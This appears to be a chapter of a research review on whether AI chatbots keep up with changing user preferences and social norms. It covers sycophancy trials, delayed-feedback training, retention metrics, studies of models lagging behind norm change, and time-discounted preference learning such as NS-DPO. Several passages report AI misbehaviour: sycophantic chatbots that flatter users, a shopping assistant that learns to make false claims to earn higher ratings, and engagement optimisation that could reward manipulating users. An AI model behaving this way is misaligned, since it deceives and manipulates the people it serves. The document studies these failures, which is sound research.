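People became sadder about their conversations ending, a sign of attachment, even as they found the warm chatbots less engaging. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose access, so part of it may be a reaction to the end of the study. At the end, 44% of people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as in a separate trial where people talked to it in only one session, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials.

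Kirk and colleagues call this a gap between liking something and wanting it. Over the month, 23% of people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. If each person's two trends were random and unrelated, 25% would show this pattern, so the share is not alarming in itself. The comparison between versions is better evidence. The researchers estimate that one more person developed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. Warm versions did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health.

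The trial also supports the idea that many people like moderate warmth. Ratings were highest at a strength of about 0.5 and lower for the warmest version. But each person used only one version, so the average could combine some people who love a very warm chatbot with others who can't stand it.

Approval of sycophancy may last longer than approval of general warmth. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans either to use no chatbot or to have twelve conversations about personal problems over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. People found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one throughout. They also felt better understood by it, and this difference grew over time, whereas in Kirk and colleagues' trial feeling understood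 declined. The results may differ because Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbot presented itself as a companion with feelings and experiences, while the sycophantic one affirmed people's own opinions.

Even so, people who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, but a developer who compared the versions only on how helpful users found them after three weeks would have missed it and chosen the sycophantic one.

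### Asking people later

After the April rollback, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. The most direct way to measure this satisfaction is to ask people again once they know how things turned out.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *RLHS* how much the timing of feedback can matter. They trained two versions of a shopping assistant. One learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought had the required resolution. Another language model gave the ratings during training. A false claim can raise a customer's hopes but doesn't change what the television can do, so the assistant gains nothing from making one under the second method.

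The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the assistants and rate it before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs:

| Training | Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | Share who regretted their decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before the outcome, so a developer could not have used those ratings to tell which one was misleading its customers. But every customer in this experiment had one stated requirement and learned within minutes whether the product met it. No single event shows whether a month of compliments was good for someone, so simulating that outcome would require guesswork.

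In everyday use, the outcome takes longer to arrive and is harder to detect. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tested a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot's response right away and again when they opened an email on a related topic, 44 hours later on average. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy before a colleague explained that the policy no longer applied. Of the 71 responses that people rated twice, trust fell for 32 and rose for 8. This is weak evidence because the study had eight participants and tested five qualities, and only trust changed significantly, and barely (p = 0.045).

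Late ratings also make it hard to tell which reply deserves the credit or the blame. If someone exchanges 200 messages with a chatbot in a month and then rates it 4 out of 10, the rating applies to all of them. Reinforcement learning can pass a late reward back to earlier actions, but with the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a rating that arrives after 30 further replies counts only about 4% as much as an immediate one (0.9³⁰). A higher discount factor gives the late rating more weight but also spreads it over more replies, including many that didn't influence it.

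A developer can avoid this problem by randomly assigning users to whole versions, waiting, and then asking everyone how satisfied they are. But each comparison takes months. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, so it might have replaced a version before a three-month trial of it ended.

### Counting who comes back

Companies therefore often use early signs that predict long-term behaviour. The published examples from 2026 mostly come from recommendation systems. Netflix's *GenRec* (2026) learns from viewing histories and gives more weight to choices that past data link to long-term satisfaction, because direct long-term measures are noisy and delayed. Pinterest's *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) defines the goal as whether a user returns within a set period, and uses what the user does shortly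 after a recommendation as a substitute in training. *SaFRO* (2026), a system for short-video search, uses the time until the next visit, which has to be adjusted for how active each person usually is, since someone who visits every day will be back tomorrow even after a bad search.

Whether users return to a chatbot can reveal things that their ratings miss. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that long waits for a chatbot's answers made people less likely to keep asking questions, although the extra waiting had no detectable effect on their votes on the answers. But people who return more often don't necessarily approve more. Users in OpenAI's A/B test came back more often to HH, the version that the company had to withdraw. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people grew more attached to chatbots that they found less engaging. Training a system to maximise return visits could therefore make people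 want it more without liking it more, and could end up rewarding the system for manipulating them.

Satisfaction surveys have a different weakness, because people who dislike a chatbot may stop using it and drop out of the average. Suppose 60 of 100 colleagues rate the joking assistant at 8 out of 10 and the other 40 rate it at 3, for an average of 6. If 30 of those 40 mute the assistant, the average among the remaining users rises to 7.3, although nobody has changed their mind. Kirk and colleagues largely avoided this problem by paying participants. Of these, 91% stayed to the end, and the dropout rate did not differ between versions.

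*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chatbots, proposes following the same users for six to twelve months, which could separate satisfaction from the effect of dissatisfied users leaving. The developer of the joking assistant could do this on a small scale by randomly assigning employees to the old or new version for three months. At the end, it should ask everyone, including those who muted the assistant in the first week, which replies they would still want.

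## Do trained models keep up when norms change?

A society's norms usually take years or decades to change. Language models learn these norms from text written over many years and from people's feedback during training, and a trained model stays the same until someone updates it. In tests from 2026, models described societies' recent attitudes fairly well, but they reproduced only part of the change in those attitudes. Their answers often resembled an older survey more than the latest one.

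### How fast do norms change?

Everyday norms change slowly. Eriksson and colleagues compared the Global Study of Everyday Norms, carried out in 2023 and 2024, with a survey by Gelfand and colleagues from 2000 to 2003. Both surveys covered the same 12 behaviours in the same 10 situations, and the main comparison includes 22 societies. The table shows the change for eight of the behaviours on the scale from -2.5 to 2.5:

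| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 22 of 22 |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 21 of 22 |
| Eating | +0.28 | 19 of 22 |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 20 of 22 |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 13 of 22 |
| Laughing out loud | -0.19 | 9 of 22 |
| Arguing | -0.31 | 3 of 22 |
| Flirting | -0.34 | 4 of 22 |

An assistant that followed the norms of twenty years ago would be too strict about headphones and too relaxed about flirting. But even the largest of these changes is small compared with the effect of the situation, which can raise or lower a behaviour's rating by about 2 points. The two surveys also asked different people, which may explain some of the change.

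Norms became stricter for behaviour that people consider inconsiderate, as the researchers had expected. Norms about vulgar behaviour also became stricter, which they had not expected. They suggest that people have become more sensitive to offending others, and may therefore object to vulgarity in public even if they personally mind it less.

Attitudes to political and social questions can change much more. For *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) collected 10,360 cases in which surveys asked the same question in the same country in two different years. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who considered army rule a very bad way to govern fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018.

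To measure such a shift, the researchers calculated how far people's answers had moved along the scale, as a proportion of the largest possible move:

d = Σ |F_new(k) - F_old(k)| / (K - 1)

Here K is the number of possible answers, and F(k) is the share of people who chose answer k or an earlier one on the scale. The question about army rule had four answers, from very good to very bad, so the shift is (0.121 + 0.322 + 0.313) / 3 = 0.25. The shift was no more than 0.03 in about a quarter of the 10,360 cases and at least 0.10 in about a fifth.

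"Very bad" was still the most common answer in Bangladesh in 2018. The most common answer stayed the same in 68.2% of the cases where opinion had shifted, so a test that only asks a model for the majority view would miss most of these changes.

### Default answers often resemble older surveys

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested how up to date models' answers are. They compared the answers of four models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values in repeated rounds. They used 40 countries with at least three surveys between about 1999 and 2023, and proceeded as follows:

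1. They took ten indicators from the survey, such as national pride and the qualities people want children to learn, and combined each country's answers into two scores. One score runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from a focus on economic and physical security to a focus on self-expression. Together, the scores give the country a position on a map.
2. They asked each model what share of people would choose each answer, repeated every question ten times and averaged the results.
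3. They used the same formula to turn the model's answers into a position on the map.
4. They compared prompts that named neither a country nor a year, only the country, or both.

When the prompt named only the country, the models placed it fairly close to its position in the latest survey. Their average error ranged from 0.15 for Gemini to 0.24 for Qwen, while countries were on average 0.40 from the centre of the map.

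The researchers then looked for the survey that each answer resembled most, using the 36 countries where norms had shifted noticeably. On average, the closest survey was older than the latest one by 7.0 years for Claude, 6.0 for GPT, 4.7 for Qwen and 4.5 for Gemini. These averages include countries where the latest survey was the closest. For Claude, that was 36% of countries, so in the other 64% the closest survey was an average of about 11 years older than the latest (7.0 / 0.64). The same calculation gives 10 to 11 years for the other models.

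Many of the latest surveys are from around 2018. An answer that fits a survey taken seven years before that would describe the country as it was around 2011, about 15 years before the test.

However, the method may exaggerate the lag. The closest survey can be older than the latest one but never newer, so random errors can only increase the average lag. Daryani and colleagues counted a country as moving if its position changed by at least 0.13 in a decade, and errors of 0.15 to 0.24 could easily put an answer closer to an older survey. Three of the four models also placed countries further towards self-expression than the latest survey did, which a lag alone would not explain, because nearly all the countries had moved towards secular values and self-expression.

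A real lag could arise because training mixes text from different years. Suppose approval of a behaviour rises steadily from 40% in 2006 to 80% in 2026, and a model learns from equal amounts of text from each year without distinguishing the dates. It will estimate approval at 60%, which was correct in 2016. Pooling January's and June's preferences for the joking assistant produced the same kind of error.

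Other parts of training may move models closer to current views. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with successive rounds of the World Values Survey and found that, for the countries they tracked, the models matched the most recent round best. The researchers suggest that today's annotators influence the models through their feedback, and that mobile internet and social media have made recent text easier to collect. Daryani and colleagues also found that, averaged over countries, each model matched the latest survey best. They found the lag only when they identified the closest survey for each country separately.

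### Models understate change and miss reversals

To measure how much change the models reproduced, Daryani and colleagues gave each model the country and year of each survey, then compared how far the model and the real country had moved between the first survey and the last. In the ten countries that had moved in a clear direction, the median share of the change reproduced was 45% for Claude, 56% for Gemini, 58% for GPT and 68% for Qwen.

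The shortfall was smaller across all 36 countries that had changed, with medians from 61% to 90%, and it was not statistically significant for Gemini or Qwen. All the models also showed more change than the surveys did in the four most stable countries, although four countries are too few for a firm conclusion.

A model could reproduce some of the change simply by making every country more secular and more focused on self-expression over time. Daryani and colleagues therefore tested whether the models put the changes in the right periods. They compared a model's change for a country in each period with the country's real change, then shuffled the model's changes between periods and compared them again. If a model captures when a country changed, its changes should match the real ones better in their original order.

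Only Gemini passed this test in every version of the analysis. Qwen reproduced the largest share of the change but showed no sign of placing it in the right periods, which suggests it mostly followed the general trend.

Countries that reverse direction are a harder test, because a model that follows the general trend will predict that they continue in the same direction. The researchers identified six such countries: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Testing four models on each gave 24 cases. They counted a reversal as reproduced if the model also turned sharply at the same survey as the country and moved at least half as far as the country had around the turn.

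The models turned sharply at the right survey in seven cases, but only four of these also met the distance requirement: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. For Zimbabwe, Claude reversed direction almost completely at the right time but covered only 19% of the distance. A model that misses reversals could be especially misleading about a norm that tightens again after years of relaxing.

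Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt changed every model's average error by less than 0.01, so the year alone did not make the answers more current. The models did give different answers for different years, since they reproduced some change. Daryani and colleagues also note that a model may contain information about a period that such a simple prompt does not bring out.

### Everyday norms, now and twenty years ago

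The World Values Survey covers broad values, not how people should behave on a bus or at a funeral. Eriksson and colleagues provide more direct evidence on everyday norms by comparing language models with the Global Study. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating of each of 150 combinations of behaviour and situation in each of 90 societies.

The models' estimates differed between societies by only 43% to 49% as much, on average, as the survey ratings did, or 47% to 54% after correcting for chance variation in the survey. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, with an average correlation across societies of only 0.23 to 0.33 between their estimates and the survey ratings. GPT-5 did much better on kissing (0.62) and flirting (0.58) than on talking (0.07), perhaps because people write more explicitly about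 norms concerning vulgar behaviour.

When the prompt did not name a society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth model's answers were closest to its estimates for Australia. Users who don't say where they live may therefore get answers based on the model's estimates for an English-speaking country.

Asking the models in the local language increased the differences they estimated between societies, but made the estimates more accurate for only two of the four models. None of the models reproduced the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether asked in English or Arabic.

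The supplement to the study compares the models' estimates of change with the change between the surveys of 2000 to 2003 and 2023 to 2024. The researchers asked each model for a present-day rating and for the rating people would have given twenty years earlier, "say, in year 2003". The comparison covers 120 combinations of behaviour and situation in 26 societies:

| Model | Correlation with measured change | The same without headphones | Direction correct | The same without headphones |
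|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.24 | -0.08 | 52% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | -0.09 | 46% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 50% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.35 | 65% | 62% |
| Always guessing "more acceptable" | – | – | 56% | 51% |

Three of the models got the direction of change right less often than someone who always guessed that a behaviour had become more acceptable. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to detect some of the changes, but almost entirely because of headphones. A model can infer that change from the spread of portable music players and phones, without any other information about how norms have developed.

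Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, even with headphones excluded, but it greatly underestimated the size of the changes. Its estimates changed by only 0.23 points for each point of measured change, or 0.08 with headphones excluded.

### Where the studies agree

Saha and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a wider range of questions. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, on 408 questions from surveys between 1985 and 2022. For each model, they excluded the quarter of question-country combinations on which it did worst, so that the results would not mainly reflect a lack of basic knowledge about a country.

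If a model captures a change, its answer for each year should be closer to that year's survey than to the other year's. This happened in only 9% to 15% of cases where opinion had shifted. In 80% to 87%, both answers were closer to the same survey. The models usually got the direction of large shifts right but underestimated their size, as in the study by Daryani and colleagues.

When the prompt didn't mention a year, the newest survey was the closest match to the models' answers only 46% to 48% of the time. Naming the year improved 20% to 44% of answers, depending on the model, but made a similar share worse. It helped most for earlier years after a very large shift and little for recent years, which are the ones that matter for keeping up with current norms.

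All three studies found that models understate change. The two based on values and attitudes also found that models' default answers often resembled results from an older survey, and that naming a recent year did little to help. The studies are not entirely independent, because Saha and colleagues also used data from the World Values Survey.

The two studies differ more on how well models distinguish between countries. Daryani and colleagues found that models mostly preserved the differences in broad values, whereas Eriksson and colleagues found that models reduced the differences in everyday norms by more than half. This may be partly because researchers and journalists have written much more about national values than about where people read newspapers or talk on the phone.

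Models may also keep up better with some societies than with others. On World Values Survey questions where opinion had barely changed, Saha and colleagues found that models were similarly accurate for Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and Sub-Saharan Africa. Where opinion had shifted a lot, the models were accurate for both years in 35% of cases for Western countries, but in only 16% on average for the Middle East, North Africa, and South and Southeast Asia. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) also found that models estimated the moral values of Western societies more accurately, and that they produced inaccurate stereotypes of non-Western populations, especially in the Middle East.

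### Better than most people at estimating current norms

Other research seems to contradict these results. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* compared models' estimates of 555 American norms with the ratings of 555 people. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average rating than any person's ratings were. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of people, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

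The comparison favoured the models because they predicted the average, while people gave their own opinions. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) made it fairer in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* by asking 320 people to estimate the norms as well. All six models they tested did better than the average person. People often gave extreme answers even when asked for the population's average.

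A model can be very good at this task without keeping up with change, because norms differ much more between situations than between decades. Suppose the ratings of different combinations had a standard deviation of 1 point twenty years ago, and the changes since then have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and are unrelated to the old ratings. A model that reproduced the old ratings exactly would still account for 92% of the variation in the new ones (1 / (1 + 0.3²)). By comparison, GPT-4.5 accounted for 89% of the variation in the American ratings.

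For most everyday norms, the lag may matter less than other errors. If the acceptability of flirting fell by 0.34 points at a steady rate over about 22 years, a model seven years out of date would be wrong by only about 0.1 points. For crying, the error would be about 0.2 points. In the 90 societies of the Global Study, the models' average errors ranged from 0.68 to 0.93 points. A developer who wants an assistant to judge everyday situations better should therefore probably first find out what its users consider appropriate now. The lag is more serious when a norm changes quickly, for example after a scandal or redundancies.

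Asking several models about a norm is unlikely to reveal that their estimates are outdated. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues found that different models make similar errors, so averaging their estimates hardly improved accuracy. Averaging people's estimates helped a lot because their errors differed more. Combining people's estimates with those of the models worked best. If a norm has recently changed, people who have noticed could therefore correct an error that all the models share.

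### Describing norms and following them

The main objection to using these studies as evidence about behaviour is that they tested how models describe societies. An assistant might describe the norms of 2003 badly but treat today's users appropriately, or describe today's norms perfectly but fail to follow them. Whether an assistant is keeping up therefore depends more on its default behaviour today than on its knowledge of the past.

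A model that can state a value may still not act on it. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) examines cases in which models state socially desirable values but write advice that doesn't reflect them. For instance, an assistant might correctly report that colleagues now dislike jokes about workload and still include one in its next reply.

Models also seem to agree more when they estimate norms than when they give their own moral judgements. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a study of models' advice and the norms of online advice, cites Sachdeva and van Nuenen's finding that models often disagree about everyday dilemmas. If a model's judgements followed directly from its estimates of social norms, models with similar estimates should agree more often. *Recognition Without Authorization* suggests that training on human feedback may be one reason models tend to validate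 users and hedge their advice. Such habits could persist even if a model estimated a community's current norms accurately.

Agreement may be greater on simpler questions. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* tested 21 models with 43,200 prompts about people who either helped someone or refused to. All but one judged it good to help a person with a good reputation and bad to refuse. Instructions in the prompt, particularly those that stated a goal, could change the models' judgements. Judging a stranger in a story is closer to behaviour than estimating a survey result is, but it still differs from deciding how to treat a user.

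Researchers could test behaviour more directly by comparing what models and people write in response to the same problem. Aarhus University's *Naturalistic Measure of Social Norms Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether two free-form responses to a social dilemma offer matching solutions. Researchers could collect new responses from people every few years to see whether newer models' responses change in the same way. They would need to include ordinary requests as well as dilemmas, because an assistant may behave differently when it isn't asked about norms.

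### Newer models and newer information

Newer models are not necessarily better at estimating everyday norms. In the Global Study, GPT-5.4 had an average error of 0.93 points, compared with 0.87 for the older GPT-5, and it understated the differences between societies slightly more. But GPT-5 reasoned before answering and GPT-5.4 did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of newer training. It is also weak evidence of whether models keep up with changing norms, because everyday norms would hardly have changed in the seven months between the two versions.

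A better experiment would train two copies of the same model, one on older text and feedback and the other on newer text and feedback, with everything else the same. Both copies would then answer the same users. If Liu and colleagues are right that present-day annotators make models reflect more recent norms, replacing only the feedback should change the model's behaviour. However, the model might move towards the annotators' norms instead of those of its users.

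Saha and colleagues suggest training models on dated sources and teaching them to predict how answers change between surveys. This could help a model distinguish an old norm from a current one, but the model would still need new data to learn about a change that began after its training.

Developers can also put current information about norms in the prompt. For example, they could tell the joking assistant, "Last week, 70 of 100 employees said that jokes about workload were no longer acceptable." If they gave it only the date, it would still have to rely on what it learned about its colleagues in training. To test this, developers could give the assistant the same requests with and without the survey result, and ask employees to judge the replies without knowing which prompt was used. If the assistant can repeat the result but its replies are no more appropriate, the problem is no longer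 outdated information.

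## Can a learning algorithm follow changing feedback?

Developers who retrain a system on new feedback have to decide how much of the old feedback to use. If the developer of the joking assistant keeps every reaction, the assistant learns an average of past and present preferences, but if the developer keeps only last week's reactions, the assistant may have too few to learn from. Several methods compromise between these options, and in simulations they follow changing preferences well. However, they rely on assumptions about how fast preferences change, and they provide no way to judge whether a change should be followed.

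### Remembering and forgetting

Suppose the assistant gets one reaction a day to its workload jokes. Approval has been falling by 0.2 percentage points a day and is now about 50%. The assistant estimates today's approval by averaging the most recent reactions:

| Reactions averaged | Typical error from chance | Error from outdated reactions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 points | 1 point | 16 points |
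| 50 | 7 points | 5 points | 9 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 10 points | 11 points |

More reactions reduce the error from chance, but they also include more days on which the jokes were more popular than they are now. If n is the number of reactions and δ the daily change in approval, the squared error is roughly

1/(4n) + (δn/2)²

This is smallest when n³ = 1/(2δ²), which gives 50 reactions in the example. If approval fell eight times as fast, the best number would be a quarter as large, or about 12.

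There are three standard ways to limit how much old feedback counts:

- A sliding window uses only the most recent feedback, such as the last 50 reactions, and ignores the rest.
- Exponential discounting is a form of recency weighting that multiplies the weight of all earlier feedback by a number below 1 at every step. With a discount of 0.95, feedback from ten steps ago counts 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, as much as today's.
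- Restarts discard everything the learner knows, either on a schedule or when something seems to have changed.

### How much change can a learner keep up with?

Researchers usually study this question with the multi-armed bandit, a simplified form of reinforcement learning named after slot machines. At each step the learner picks one of K options and sees a reward for that option only. Its regret is the total reward expected from picking the best option at each step, minus the total expected from its own choices.

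If rewards could change without limit, no learner could promise low regret. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, therefore set a variation budget V, a cap on the total change over T steps:

Σ maxₖ |μₜ₊₁(k) - μₜ(k)| ≤ V

Here μₜ(k) is the expected reward of option k at step t, and the sum adds the largest change in any option's expected reward between consecutive steps. An overnight fall in the expected reward for a joke from 0.8 to 0.3 uses 0.5 of the budget. A fall of 0.005 a day for 100 days uses the same amount, and a full recovery afterwards would use another 0.5.

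Besbes and colleagues proved that in the worst case, the regret of even the best algorithm grows in proportion to

(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

apart from a factor that depends only weakly on the number of options. With fixed rewards, it need only grow with the square root of T. Ignoring constants, a million choices would cost about 10,000 in regret when rewards change and 1,000 when they don't. To halve the average regret per choice, the learner needs eight times as many choices under a fixed budget, compared with four times as many when nothing changes.

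The proof's worst case divides time into batches and makes one randomly chosen option slightly better than the others in each batch. The advantage is so small that the learner can't reliably identify the best option before the batch ends. It then has to start searching again, because nothing it learned helps in the next batch.

Dividing the formula by T gives an average regret per choice proportional to (KV/T)^(1/3), which depends on V/T, the amount of change per choice. If preferences keep changing at a steady rate, the guarantee doesn't improve however long the assistant has been learning. Occasional jumps are easier to handle. Besbes and colleagues note that regret can again grow with the square root of T if the best option changes only a limited number of times and the designer knows this in advance. A single announcement about redundancies may therefore cause the assistant less regret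 than years of small shifts in taste.

Besbes and colleagues also showed that simple scheduled restarts come close to the best possible result. Their algorithm, Rexp3, discards everything it has learned after

(K ln K)^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3)

choices. With two options, 1,000 choices and a budget of 1, it restarts after about 112 choices. With a budget of 8 it restarts after about 28, a quarter as many, which is the same relationship as in the averaging example. In simulations with two options whose rewards rose and fell like waves, regret grew roughly in proportion to T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67.

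*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) proved that periodic resets, sliding windows and discount factors can all achieve the lowest possible growth in worst-case regret. Choosing how much to forget is harder, because in practice nobody knows the variation budget. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) presents an algorithm called BOB ("bandit over bandit") that tries different window lengths and learns which give the most reward. In simulations where the budget grew over time, BOB had much lower regret than a sliding-window algorithm.

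### Adding dates to preference training

Bandit algorithms learn while they act, but developers usually train language models on stored comparisons. Standard direct preference optimisation (DPO) weights all comparisons equally, whatever their date. Son, Bankes and colleagues (*Right Now, Wrong Then*, 2025) adapted DPO to changing preferences by exponentially discounting older comparisons. Their method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), changes DPO in three steps.

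It starts by adding a date, the time step t, to each comparison. The Bradley-Terry model changes accordingly, so that an answer's hidden score can differ from one step to the next:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = exp(r(A, t)) / [exp(r(A, t)) + exp(r(B, t))]

The model should learn the scores that apply now, at time T, but all the comparisons are from earlier steps. NS-DPO doesn't try to predict how the scores have moved. It uses old comparisons as imperfect evidence about the present and gives each of them the weight

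γ^(T - t - 1)

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Comparisons from the most recent step have a weight of 1, those from the step before have a weight of γ, and so on.

Finally, NS-DPO puts these weights into the quantity that DPO minimises in training:

Loss = -Σ γ^(T - t - 1) × ln σ(h)

The sum runs over all comparisons, and σ(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(-h)) is the probability that the model gives to the person's actual choice. As in ordinary DPO, h is the difference between the two answers' rewards. The discount shrinks the correction from an old comparison without changing its direction. With γ = 1, the method is ordinary DPO.

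To see what the discount does, suppose a developer has collected the same number of comparisons in each of 100 time steps, and preferences flipped for the last 20. The table shows how much influence the outdated comparisons have. It also shows how many equally weighted steps would give an estimate with the same amount of noise:

| Method | Influence of outdated comparisons | Equivalent number of steps |
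|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 80% | 100 |
| Discount of 0.99 | 71% | 92 |
| Discount of 0.95 | 35% | 39 |
| Discount of 0.9 | 12% | 19 |
| Window of 20 steps | 0% | 20 |

Suppose 80% of people preferred the joke to the plain reply before the flip, and 20% do now. A model trained with equal weights will estimate that 68% prefer the joke, and will keep joking. With a discount of 0.95, the estimate falls to about 41%, so the model favours the plain reply but still overestimates the joke's popularity. At this discount, the new comparisons outweigh the old ones from 14 steps after the flip. A window of exactly 20 steps would be ideal here, but we can choose it only because we know when the change happened.

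Son and colleagues also proved a limit on how much worse the trained model can be than the best possible model at time T. They did this for a simplified class of models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. Apart from logarithmic factors, the limit is proportional to

d × B^(1/2) × n^(-1/4)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons, and B is a variation budget for the feature weights. When preferences are fixed, standard methods achieve n^(-1/2). With 10,000 comparisons, n^(-1/4) is 0.1 and n^(-1/2) is 0.01. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many comparisons if preferences drift and four times as many if they don't.

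This comparison assumes that the variation budget stays the same while comparisons accumulate. The proof requires a similar number of comparisons at every time step, so collecting more takes longer, and preferences may change further in the meantime. If B grows in proportion to n, the limit gets larger and the proof no longer guarantees anything useful, though the method may still work.

### The experiments on Llama 2

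Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023 that is far weaker than those of 2026. They measured accuracy as the share of new pairs of answers for which the trained model favoured the currently preferred one, so guessing would give 50%.

To simulate gradual drift, the researchers used survey answers on global issues from different countries. Preferences matched those of the United States for the first 33 of 100 time steps, moved steadily towards those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, and stayed there for the final third. NS-DPO achieved more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for methods that did not account for time. Even a perfect model would have made some errors, because individual preferences were drawn at random from each country's distribution of opinion.

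Adding the time step to the prompt and training with ordinary DPO hardly helped. In principle, a model could learn from the time steps how preferences had changed, but that did not happen here. Similarly, naming the current year did little to update models' descriptions of social norms.

To test sudden change, the researchers used two reward models that often disagree about which answer is better. One labelled the comparisons up to step 50, 65 or 80, and the other labelled the rest. They also varied the share of comparisons on which the two disagreed, from half to all. When most labels flipped and the change came late, NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than the other methods. Ordinary DPO did about as well as NS-DPO when no more than 70% of the labels flipped.

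Another experiment switched the reward from helpfulness to safety. When the change was gradual, NS-DPO beat DPO by more than 10 points.

NS-DPO also matched DPO when preferences did not change, even though a discount of 0.95 makes 100 steps of data only as informative as 39. With 10,000 training comparisons, there was probably still enough data to learn from. A company with only 200 reactions to its assistant's jokes could not count on the same result.

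The researchers created all of these changes artificially, by switching between countries or reward models, and nobody in the experiments changed their mind. Preferences were stable before and after each switch, whereas real preferences may shift on one topic and not another, or shift back. The old and new labels were also equally reliable, so recent data were always better evidence of current preferences.

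### What a single discount can't do

To choose the best discount, a developer needs to know how much preferences have changed. Son and colleagues' proof assumes that the variation budget is known and sets

γ = 1 - √(B / (dT))

In one test without a language model, the preferences had eight features and changed by a total of about 3.14 over 100 steps, for which the formula gives a discount of about 0.94. The discount did not have to be exact, since accuracy stayed above 80% for discounts from 0.5 to 0.97. The results were more sensitive to the length of a sliding window. A window of 33 steps, the length of the final stable period, worked best, while shorter ones slowed training and longer ones included outdated comparisons.

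In the switch from helpfulness to safety, however, the researchers used the date of the change to set the discount, which a developer who doesn't know that date can't do. Their formula gives a discount of about 0.76 for a change 19 steps before the end and 0.91 for one 49 steps before it. In both cases, comparisons from before the change count less than a hundredth as much as the newest ones.

A single discount also assumes that all preferences become outdated at the same rate. The staff's view of workload jokes may have reversed last month, while their view of insults has stayed the same for years. A discount low enough to discard the outdated feedback on jokes also discards good evidence about insults.

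Recency weighting can also make the estimate less accurate when the recent change is only noise. Suppose that 80% of people still prefer the joke, but during the last 20 of 100 steps the raters are tired and press buttons at random. With equal weights, the model estimates that 74% prefer the joke. With a discount of 0.95, the random answers get 65% of the weight, and the estimate falls to about 61%. Ordinary DPO underreacts to real changes because it weights all steps equally, but the discount in NS-DPO makes it respond to recent noise as well. This is why Keswani and colleagues consider such reweighting suitable for legitimate changes of judgement but not for arbitrary ones.

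Other information about each answer could help to separate the two. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses how long people take to choose as well as what they choose. If two people both pick the joke, one instantly and the other after long hesitation, a record of only their choices would miss this difference. The study shows mathematically that response times can let a reward model identify preferences it has not seen before, while choices alone may not be enough. The model adapts to examples in its input, so it doesn't need retraining for each change.

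Discounting old feedback also causes a problem in rare situations, where the most recent feedback may be old but still valid. If the hotel's assistant last received feedback about jokes at a funeral 60 steps ago, a discount of 0.95 reduces the weight of that feedback to less than 5%. Twenty funeral reactions then have about as much influence as one new reaction from a party. This wouldn't matter if the model treated funerals separately, because all the funeral feedback would be discounted equally. But a language model uses the same parameters for both events, so a stream of praise for party jokes can change how it behaves at funerals.

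NS-DPO also fits the model to preferences at the time of training. After release, the model's behaviour stays fixed until the next update, but preferences may change.

### Detecting a change

A learner could keep all its feedback while nothing changes and forget quickly when something does, but it would need a way to detect changes. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm that uses the rewards it has received to compare continuing with what it has learned to starting again.

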